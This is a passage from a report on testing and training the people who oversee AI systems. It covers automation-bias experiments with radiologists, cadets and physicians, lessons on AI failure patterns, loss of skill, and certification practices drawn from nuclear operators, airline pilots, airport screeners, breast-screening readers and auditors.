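Langer and colleagues point out that an examiner testing whether overseers catch unfair results must first choose a standard of fairness, because the right answer depends on it. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women who apply for a job have the required licence, and a hiring system invites exactly those 60 people. The result is unfair if fairness means inviting equal shares of men and women, but fair if it means treating equally qualified applicants alike. An overseer who flags the result as unfair scores a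 hit under the first standard and a false alarm under the second.

Published scores are a poor basis for pass marks. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants and 7 simulated the AI. An organisation would do better to base its pass mark on the scores that experienced overseers achieve when tested on its own system.

d′ measures a person's performance on particular material. If a new version of the system makes fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, the same overseer's d′ will fall. Gaube and colleagues note that AI systems reach users after ever shorter development cycles. Evaluators should therefore report which version a test result covers and, after a major update, retest overseers on material that includes errors the updated system makes.

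## Teaching people to evaluate a system independently

If an overseer does badly on a test with seeded errors, her organisation can replace her with someone more experienced, send her on a course or change how she works. Researchers have studied all three remedies, but few studies separate the effect of people's training from the effects of their background or working methods.

### How far experience protects

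In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
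|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test without wrong suggestions would have missed the main benefit of experience. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The 45.5% is a rough estimate because the group had only five people. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how well anyone would have rated the 12 mammograms without one.

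Readers can also be misled when a system fails to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a later study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers looked less at these cases.

Other studies also find that expertise gives partial protection. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written cases. The odds of automation bias among the more senior residents were less than a tenth of those among the juniors, though the sample was again very small. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the tutors' advantage over online recruits was no longer statistically significant when GPT-4's wrong verdicts came with written reasoning.

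It may also be hard to predict who will over-rely on an AI system. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, students who knew more about programming tended to rely on an AI assistant more appropriately, with a correlation of 0.37. But no measure taken before the task predicted which students would over-rely on it.

### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, whose education includes working with AI. They compared the cadets' results with data from 702 members of the public in nine countries, who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

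The main comparison used the easier trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the AI was right in many of the trials. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

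West Point's teaching may have contributed to this difference, but the two groups also differed in other ways that may have contributed. West Point selects its cadets, and they expect to use such systems in combat. The cadets took the test in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022, before many people had used AI chatbots. Cadets were also better at the task itself, getting 77% correct in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public.

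Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI, and a combined measure of AI knowledge and experience, and the gap between the groups remained. But the combined measure did not predict who followed wrong advice, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to the cadets' lessons about AI in particular. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the gap.

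Cadets were also more reluctant to change their answers in general, and did so just over half as often as the public. Some of their advantage may therefore be response bias. They were no better at accepting good advice, as both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials in the main comparison.

One result does suggest that cadets had better judgment than the public about when to trust a system. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions. Paying attention to testing is sensible in ordinary work, but it could not help in this experiment because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

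### Physicians who had taken an AI course

Qazi and colleagues' randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and included 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

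Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who received the altered recommendations also made less accurate first-choice diagnoses, by an adjusted 18.3 points.

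If the average score covers all six cases, and the errors did not lower scores on the three cases without them, the physicians lost about 28 points on each case that contained an error. The loss was probably larger among physicians who consulted ChatGPT, because it could not mislead those who never did.

Both groups had taken the course, so the trial measured the effect of the errors and not the effect of the training. To measure how far training protects physicians, researchers would also need two untrained groups, one with errors and one without:

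protection from training = points lost to errors without training − points lost to errors with training

Physicians in the trial lost 14 points even after 20 hours of teaching, but the trial did not measure how many points untrained physicians would have lost. The course prevented a loss of 11 points if they would have lost 25, and prevented nothing if they would have lost 14. The trial therefore shows that physicians remain vulnerable after the course, but it does not show that the course was useless.

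It also leaves open whether the problem has much to do with AI. A mistaken referral letter or a senior colleague's bad guess might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. The West Point experiment gives this possibility some support. Cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst (6.1%) as after advice from an AI system (6.5%), and the public's rates were also close, at 11.1% and 12.1%. If that holds for physicians, practice in checking advice from any source may matter more than a course on how language models work.

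It is also unclear whether shorter lessons help. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then diagnosed a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated it as more influential than the remaining students did, so they apparently noticed that it had changed their minds but could not reliably tell whether the change was for the better. The lecture's effect is unknown because every student received it.

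*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared 141 people who played the part of a language model in training with 133 people who received different material. The first group then reported higher AI literacy, with an average score of 55.2 against 51.4. Trust in AI fell in both groups, perhaps because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. Neither result shows that people became better at catching errors.

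### A change in the workflow

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried giving trained physicians more information while they worked. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. According to the trial's listing on DecenTrialz, physicians needed at least 10 hours of structured training on language models to qualify, including practice in evaluating their output.

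One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these two cues scored 7.6 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

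Both groups had training, so training cannot explain the difference between them. The trial is better evidence for changing the workflow than for adding another lesson. The second cue probably caused most of the difference. A general accuracy figure is the same for every case, so a physician cannot use it to tell which three of the six recommendations are wrong. But the trial tested the cues only together, so this is an inference.

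The result is weaker evidence that the physicians had learned to evaluate ChatGPT independently. They may have just followed the traffic light, relying on three other models instead of one. That would still be useful if those models caught ChatGPT's mistakes. However, leading models often make the same errors, and errors planted by a researcher may be easier for the three models to spot than the ones ChatGPT makes by itself. A hospital would need to test the traffic light on real mistakes before relying on it.

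### Teaching where a system fails

A more specific lesson describes the kinds of cases a system tends to get wrong. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people such patterns. The lessons improved people's accuracy when a model helped them classify images, but not when GPT-3.5-turbo helped them answer exam questions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tried to find out why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

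They first asked whether language models had any failure patterns worth teaching, and used two measures to decide:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all the system's errors

error ratio = wrong outputs that fit the pattern ÷ right outputs that fit the pattern

Suppose a system reads 1,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong. It gets 40 of the 120 handwritten invoices wrong and 80 right. The category "handwritten invoices" then has a coverage of 40% (40 of the 100 errors) and an error ratio of 0.5 (40 wrong to 80 right). An overseer who checks all 120 can find 40 errors, whereas a random sample of 120 invoices would contain only about 12. She would still miss the 60 errors in printed invoices, so a lesson about handwriting could not replace random audits.

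Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill each one required, then looked for patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means that the model is wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%, so a person who learned it would have no guide to the other 88.8%. Two models, both now old, are too few to establish a trend, but an improved system may leave fewer obvious patterns to teach.

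Poor descriptions of the patterns may also have weakened the earlier lessons. The 2023 method never averaged above 3.25 on a five-point scale of how well its descriptions matched known patterns. Showing GPT-4o the failed questions and asking what they had in common often worked better.

The researchers also questioned judging a lesson by people's final accuracy, because someone may correctly recognise that a model will fail on a question but be unable to answer it herself. They therefore measured whether people could predict the model's failures. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. The participants then studied the model's strengths and weaknesses and decided again for the same 20 questions.

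After the lesson, 18 of the 20 people predicted failures more accurately. Those without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it. Because everyone took the lesson and saw the same questions twice, some of the gain may have come from answering them a second time.

The lesson also made people worse on some subjects:

| Subject of the question | Predictions correct before the lesson | After the lesson |
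|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lesson mentioned nearly all the subjects on which people improved. On the subjects where they got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that did not clearly fit. People can memorise a pattern and misapply it, so a course should include practice in recognising cases that look like the pattern but do not fit it. The experiment did not test whether people who predict failures better also catch more errors in outputs, which overseers have to do.

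### Practice with a system that fails

An overseer can also learn about failures by experiencing them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others were only told that it might fail.

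Participants who had experienced missed alarms monitored the process better and overlooked fewer faults when no alarm sounded. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully than the others, and they followed wrong diagnoses just as often.

An AI course should therefore probably include examples of each type of failure that matters. A radiologist who has practised finding bleeds that the software missed may still accept its false alarms. The experiment was small and did not test whether practice with wrong diagnoses would have helped people reject them.

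The finding is more hopeful than a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Both can be true if training can reduce some errors without eliminating the bias. The experiment also suggests that experiencing a failure helps more than being warned about it, at least for missed alarms.

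In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey), participants worked with an aid for different lengths of time before it failed, and for some this was its second failure. Failures affected how people treated the aid more than periods in which it worked well did.

Practice with failures is therefore a powerful way to teach, but it can also make people trust a system too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of studies of clinicians, describes cases where trust collapsed after people saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected. An overseer who leaves a course convinced that the system is useless will reject many correct outputs. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling trainees how often the system errs and by including enough correct outputs for them to practise accepting.

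### What to include in a course

The evidence suggests four things to teach, though the support for each differs.

| What to teach | Best evidence | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| The system's failure patterns | Most people in the experiment by Stringham and colleagues predicted failures better, but an earlier lesson did not improve answers to exam questions | Limited |
| Routines for checking outputs | People resist wrong advice better when software makes them decide first or wait | Moderate for enforced routines, weak for lessons alone |
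| Recognition of errors, through feedback on seeded ones | Feedback on known cases reduced misses in field and laboratory experiments, sometimes with more false alarms | Moderate for similar errors, weak for unfamiliar ones |
| When to pass a case to someone else | Mostly proposals | Weak |

A checking routine is easy to teach, but people can easily skip it. In the experiments on deciding first, participants could not see the system's output until they had made their own decision, so the results do not show that people would wait voluntarily after an hour's lesson. If a routine matters, an organisation should build it into the software and use the lesson to teach what to check.

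*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes a course for clinicians that combines several of these parts. Clinicians would assess the patient before consulting the AI, look systematically for evidence that contradicts its advice, and practise on simulated cases with deliberately wrong recommendations. When the advice conflicts with the patient's condition, they would pause before deciding. These proposals are sensible, but the paper reports no test of whether the course works.

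Escalating a case depends on recognising that one cannot settle it alone, and people's own impressions are an uncertain guide to this. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, students could only partly recognise when they had over-relied on the AI (a correlation of 0.36). *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when an AI tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy, so a rule such as "ask for help when you feel unsure" would have missed many of the cases where they needed help.

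A better rule would base escalation on the evidence available. For example, a hospital could require a second radiologist to read a scan whenever the software and the first radiologist disagree and there is no earlier scan to compare. Trainers could test the rule by including some cases that nobody can settle from the material provided. A good candidate would escalate those and decide the rest herself. Escalation also makes knowledge of failure patterns more useful, because an overseer who recognises a risky case can pass it on even if she cannot find the right answer.

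### Losing the ability to work without the system

An overseer who is competent after training may become less so through years of working with the system. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The usual measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one.

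*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which the detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began to use AI routinely, a relative drop of about a fifth. If the drop reflects a loss of skill, the doctors became less able to catch the system's misses.

A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that, because the later patients may have had fewer adenomas or the clinics may have become busier. Sánchez therefore treats the study as a reason for further research and concludes that existing evidence does not show how large such effects are or how long they last.

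A hospital could fail to notice that its doctors have become less able to work alone, because AI can improve the hospital's overall results while it is in use. In a randomised trial with 685 patients that Sánchez also describes, AI increased the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with and without AI, which would reveal such a decline.

Bainbridge's argument about unused skills suggests that regular practice without AI might prevent the decline. None of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraised tested this remedy. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning some doctors to regular unaided practice and comparing both groups' unaided detection rates a year later. If the doctors practiced on real patients, they might miss adenomas that AI would have caught. Using recorded procedures or simulators would avoid that risk, but the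 researchers would then have to check that the skill carries over to live examinations.

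## Professions that certify people by watching them perform

Some occupations require people to show at fixed intervals that they can still do the job, even if there are no signs that they have lost a skill. They are tested either in a simulator or on cases with known answers. Nuclear control-room operators, airline pilots, airport X-ray screeners and British mammogram readers all take such tests, and all have to notice rare problems among mostly normal information. Nuclear power also has a well-documented case of people trusting a machine's report about itself.

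### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, water stopped flowing to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the pressure rose until a relief valve opened, as designed, to let out steam and water. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.

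After a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open about a year before the accident, the plant installed a control panel light to help operators monitor it. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the operators relied on the light, believed the valve was shut and did not heed other indications. The valve continued to leak for more than two hours.

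BTW Media lists four of those indications: the drain pipe was hotter than normal, radiation was rising in the building around the reactor, a sump there was filling up, and the pressure of the cooling water was falling. Each was an independent check on the light. But no instrument combined them to show directly that the valve was open, and the operators took about two hours and 22 minutes to close a second valve to stop the leak.

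The operators also drew the wrong conclusion from a gauge. An emergency system had automatically started pumping water into the reactor. The operators saw a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank below the relief valve, and feared that the whole system was filling up. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. But the level in the pressurizer did not show how much water covered the core, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the flow alone. So an overseer who looks beyond a system's report also has to understand what the other evidence means.

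The operators' training had left them unprepared, but the Commission did not blame them alone. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that recorded the alarms ran more than an hour behind. There had also been a warning in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency flow. That incident had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% of its power and the operators closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do. Examining individual operators would not have fixed the panel or passed on the warning from Davis-Besse.

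### How the United States licenses reactor operators

In the United States, only people with a personal licence and trainees under supervision may work the controls of a commercial reactor. The rules are in Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Operators' Licenses*, which is online in the eCFR. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grants a licence if the candidate is medically fit and passes a written examination and an operating test, which consists of a walkthrough and a simulator test. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (2021) describes what a new reactor operator has to do.

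| Part of the examination | What the candidate does | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Written examination | Answers questions on reactor theory and on the plant's systems, instruments and procedures, for up to six hours | At least 80%, with no rounding up |
| Walkthrough | Carries out 15 separate tasks, most in the control room or simulator and the rest in the plant | A set standard for each task, and a strict time limit for some |
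| Simulator test | Handles two or three scenarios of 1 to 1.5 hours each as part of a crew | Performance standards for her actions, especially those critical to safety |

In four to six of the walkthrough tasks, the candidate must depart from the usual steps and use an alternative method from the plant's procedures. At least one of these tasks must be new or modified, so she cannot rely entirely on practice. The simulator scenarios include instrument and equipment failures as well as major disturbances. The NRC advises examiners to avoid events that only require the crew to acknowledge an alarm and confirm that the automatic equipment has worked, since these events reveal little about competence. Faults that develop slowly, such as a small, growing leak, are more informative because examiners can see how the crew treats an early sign of trouble.

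Examiners also have to decide in advance what counts as failure. The NRC gives the example of a task that requires an operator to start a pump if the pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. This standard is inadequate because someone who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet it. The examiner has to set a lower limit, below which starting the pump counts as too late.

In a crew, one person's skill can hide another's weakness. If a candidate starts to make a mistake and a colleague corrects it, the examiner treats the mistake as though the candidate had made it. If she notices a colleague's mistake but does not correct it, the examiner may conclude that she agrees with what the colleague did.

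An operator's NRC licence lasts up to six years, covers only one facility, and expires early if she leaves her employer. While she holds it, she must complete successive requalification programmes, each no longer than 24 months, and take a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. She must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. If she works fewer, she must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction before resuming her duties.

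In a standard requalification programme, operators practise handling both large and small leaks of cooling water every year. Every two years, they also practise handling a failure of the instruments that monitor the nuclear reaction and a malfunction of an automatic control system. The NRC can approve a different programme if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis of the job.

A candidate who fails the examination may reapply after two months. After a second failure she has to wait six months, and after any later failure two years. Each time she reapplies, her employer has to describe her extra training. If a licensed operator fails to requalify, the NRC may require her to complete more training before she returns to licensed duties.

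Employers do much of the testing. A plant's owner may write the initial examination and mark the written part, though the NRC has to approve the content. Staff who know what is in the examination may not teach the candidates or hint at what it will cover. Every operator also had to pass a requalification examination conducted by the NRC during each six-year licence, until the NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) removed that requirement. Employers now usually conduct these tests under NRC-approved programmes. A company short of operators has a reason to pass the ones it tests, so it matters that the NRC can still examine operators itself.

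These examinations can be trusted mainly because they resemble the work. The content comes partly from an analysis of what operators do at the candidate's own plant. The simulator must respond as that plant would, and its owner must keep testing it and correct any differences. This is good evidence that the test covers the right skills, but it does not show that operators with higher scores handle real emergencies better. Serious accidents are too rare for that comparison.

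### Airline pilots and Air France 447

Pilots also qualify on particular equipment. A type rating permits a pilot to fly one type of aircraft, or a few closely related ones, and she earns it by training and passing a test, usually in a simulator. In Europe, she must pass a proficiency check every year to keep the rating, and her airline also checks her about every six months. The standard US rules require captains to pass a check at least once a year, with another check or a simulator session in between. A pilot who fails may not fly that type for the airline until she shows she can do so properly.

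Frequent checks can still miss a weakness if they leave out the situation that exposes it. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The airspeed readings became unreliable and the autopilot switched off. The pilots could still see the aircraft's nose angle and engine power. A known combination of the two produces a predictable speed, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed uses this.

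Instead, the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed and slowed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and it fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board. A stall warning sounded, but it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer treated the reading as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. As with the light at Three Mile Island, the absence of a warning did not mean the system was safe.

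French investigators found that the two co-pilots had never trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. Regulators later required more practice in manual flying and in recovering from stalls and other upsets, partly because of this accident and partly because of the crash of a regional airliner near Buffalo, New York, earlier that year. US airline pilots must now practise flying with unreliable airspeed and recovering from a full stall. Many simulators first needed better models of how an aircraft behaves in a stall, because practice in an inaccurate simulator might have taught pilots the wrong response.

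The evidence for pilots' checks has the same gap as the evidence for reactor operators' examinations, because few pilots ever have a serious accident. A pilot in a scheduled check also knows that something is about to go wrong. The NRC acknowledges that its own simulator tests have this problem, and warns that too much time between faults can put undue stress on operators waiting for the next one.

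### Fictitious threats in real bags

Airport security avoids some of this problem by testing X-ray screeners while they work. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports a threat or clears the bag, she learns that the threat was fictitious and whether she caught it. This is much like seeding errors in an overseer's normal queue and giving her immediate feedback. It also makes threats less rare, which should help reduce the misses that rarity causes.

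The airport can calculate the share of fictitious threats each screener catches, but it needs many of them to compare individual screeners. A screener who catches 80 of 100 has an estimated detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. An average across all the pictures can also hide a weakness. If 90 of the 100 were guns and knives, she could have missed every bomb and still scored 80%.

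In the European Union, X-ray screeners must renew their certification at least every three years. Recertification includes a standardised image interpretation test and an evaluation of their performance at work, which can include the projection results. Screeners who do not recertify in time lose their permission to screen. In the United States, screeners have an annual evaluation, and those who fail an operational test must complete remedial training before they resume the task they failed.

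Because the results come from real shifts, they need less extrapolation than simulator scores. But an inserted picture may look less natural than a real knife in a bag, and experienced screeners may recognise pictures they have seen before. The method also tests only whether a screener notices a suspicious shape on the screen, not whether she and her colleagues would find the object when they searched the bag.

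### Test scores and cancers found

Breast screening makes it easier to check whether a test predicts performance, because readers judge thousands of mammograms and hospitals eventually learn whether many of the women had cancer.

US regulation of doctors who read mammograms relies heavily on how many they read. Federal rules require them to interpret at least 960 examinations every 24 months, and those who read fewer must work under supervision for a time before reading independently again. This requirement is easy to check, but meeting it is weak evidence of skill. *Look how far we have come*, an article about training for mammogram readers, estimates that 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened in high-income countries have cancer. At that rate, 960 examinations would include only about 8 to 14 cancers. If there were 8 and a reader found all 8, she would have shown, with 95% confidence, only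 that she finds more than 69% of cancers.

According to the article, clinical audits can take several years to collect enough data to judge a reader. This is partly because screening rounds are one to three years apart, and a cancer that a reader misses may not be found until the next one.

Britain uses cases with known answers to get results sooner. Every breast screening reader in the UK has to take part in the PERFORMS scheme, according to Yan Chen, James and colleagues (2023) in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?* Twice a year, the scheme provides a set of 60 cases, typically with a high share of difficult cancers. Readers receive their results to help them improve, so the scheme is more an educational tool than a licence examination. It can also address a particular fault. In October 2021, when readers were recalling a growing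 number of healthy women for further tests, the scheme added an optional set on features that need no further investigation.

The test distinguishes newcomers from experienced readers. Yan Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers on the PERFORMS scheme*, compared 59 newcomers with 726 experienced readers on the same difficult cases. The newcomers found 72% of the cancers and the experienced readers found 86%. It is less clear which group was better at clearing healthy women, because the experienced readers did better according to the paper's text but worse according to its printed figures.

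Studies disagree about how well the test predicts a reader's performance in the clinic. According to Yan Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018), an earlier regional study found a strong correlation between PERFORMS results and real-life cancer detection. Yan Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of clinical records and found a much weaker correlation with cancer detection rates, 0.19 (95% confidence interval about 0.10 to 0.28). The scores therefore accounted for less than 4% of the variation in detection rates, and they did not correlate significantly with how often readers recalled women for further tests.

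The test may be better than this suggests, because clinical records are imprecise too. A reader's detection rate depends partly on how many of the women she happens to screen have cancer. Chance variation in either measure lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the clinical record)

Reliability here means the share of the variation between readers that reflects lasting differences rather than chance. With invented reliabilities of 0.7 for the test and 0.4 for the clinical record, an observed correlation of 0.19 would imply a true one of about 0.36, so noisy records could hide a moderate relationship. The comparison also included only readers who had already qualified, which left out people whose low scores might have predicted poor work most clearly.

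The 2023 abstract's statement that PERFORMS "accurately reflects" real-life reading still seems too strong. The 2019 results support treating a low score as a good reason to examine a reader's clinical record, but not as proof that she is a poor reader. On average, readers who did poorly in clinical practice at both finding cancers and clearing healthy women scored lower than readers who found many cancers, but the groups overlapped heavily.

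*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, a smaller study, compared the annual cancer detection rates of 41 readers in two periods around the year they first used test sets. Readers who found more of the cancers in the tests tended to improve more in the clinic (a correlation of 0.69), but so did readers who cleared fewer healthy women in the tests (a correlation of −0.53). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a greater willingness to recall women rather than greater skill at spotting cancer. All 41 readers used the test sets, so the study cannot show that the tests caused the improvement.

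### How far the comparison holds for AI

Mammogram reading is probably the closest of the four jobs to checking AI output, because readers make a long series of separate judgments and serious errors are rare. The weak correlation in mammogram reading suggests that a short test of AI overseers might identify some of the worst overseers but would not reliably rank the rest.

Much of the design of these tests could still apply to overseers of AI systems. An examiner could include cases in which the system wrongly reports, with a high confidence score, that everything is in order, while the original records show the error. The Three Mile Island operators faced this situation. The examiner could also define when an intervention comes too late, as the NRC does. For a system that pays invoices, the overseer might have to stop a false one before the money leaves the account. The rules on crews would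 be useful where two people check the same output, because a pair can do well even if one of them contributes nothing.

The US volume rule would be harder to adapt, because a person can approve 960 outputs without looking at them properly, and she learns little if nobody tells her which were wrong. Counting the cases with known answers on which she received feedback would be more informative.

Software also changes faster than reactors or aircraft. If a supplier replaced its model every four months, a 24-month requalification cycle would span six models. Under the nuclear rules, a simulator that trainees use to gain the control-room experience they need for a licence must match the most recent fuel load in their own reactor. By the same reasoning, a certificate for AI oversight should lapse when the system has a major update, even if the certificate's term has not run out.

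Nobody can damage a real reactor to examine an operator, so the nuclear industry has to build a simulator and keep proving that it is accurate. AI is easier to simulate in one respect, because an organisation can often run its actual system on past cases, with the outputs disconnected from real customers or patients. The examiner still cannot make the system produce every kind of error on demand.

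A more serious difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose AI model can fail, so a model may fail in a way that no examiner thought to include. The nuclear rules, by contrast, list 27 operations and faults for operators to practise, including steam leaks, lost power and stuck control rods.

But the nuclear industry's list was also inadequate before Three Mile Island. The President's Commission found that regators had concentrated on large leaks, although a 1974 safety study had shown that small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island were much more likely and could have the same consequences. Given how many years US reactors had run, the Commission wrote, such an accident "should have been expected". The industry had also seen a similar failure at Davis-Besse. AI developers and their customers could avoid repeating that mistake by sharing reports of failures,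 especially as many organisations use the same model. Even so, a test built from past failures would measure how well overseers handle known problems much better than how well they handle new ones.

Performance tests also need answers that examiners can agree on. An operator either starts the pump in time or does not, and a biopsy can usually establish whether a woman has cancer. Some AI outputs can also be checked against a record, such as a payslip that shows whether a system misread an applicant's income. Others, such as an open-ended research paper or a hiring decision with disputed standards of fairness, have no agreed answer. Examiners could test whether a candidate checks the sources, finds contradictions and refers cases she cannot settle, but they could not honestly score her final judgment as right or wrong.

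The NRC's new Part 53, an optional set of rules for new reactors, makes the need for a personal licence depend on the plant's design. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Another law firm, Perkins Coie, explains that plants whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones.

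The same principle could limit the burden of certification for AI. An organisation might require a demanding test only where safety depends on a person catching the system's errors, and use simpler training elsewhere. Simpler training would require strong evidence that the system is safe enough without that person. Organisations often appoint overseers because they lack this evidence.

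## Professions that limit reliance on the word of the party examined

Financial auditors, bank model validators, engineers and lawyers often have to approve material that someone else prepared, and their professions limit what they may accept without checking. Tests for pilots and reactor operators focus on how well people perform, whereas these rules also cover the evidence they need before signing.

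### What auditors may accept as evidence

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are fairly presented. The company writes the statements, keeps most of the records and pays the auditor. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of public companies. Its standard on audit evidence is *AS 1105*.

Under this standard, an auditor may question the company's staff, but their answers alone are not sufficient evidence for a relevant claim in the accounts. If a finance manager says that a customer owes $2 million, the auditor also needs evidence such as the signed contract, a later payment or a reply from the customer. The standard ranks evidence partly by where it came from and how it reached the auditor.

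| Generally more reliable | Generally less reliable |
|---|---|
| Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company | Evidence only from inside the company |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence she obtains indirectly |
| Original documents | Photocopies and scans |
| Company records protected by effective controls | Company records without such controls |

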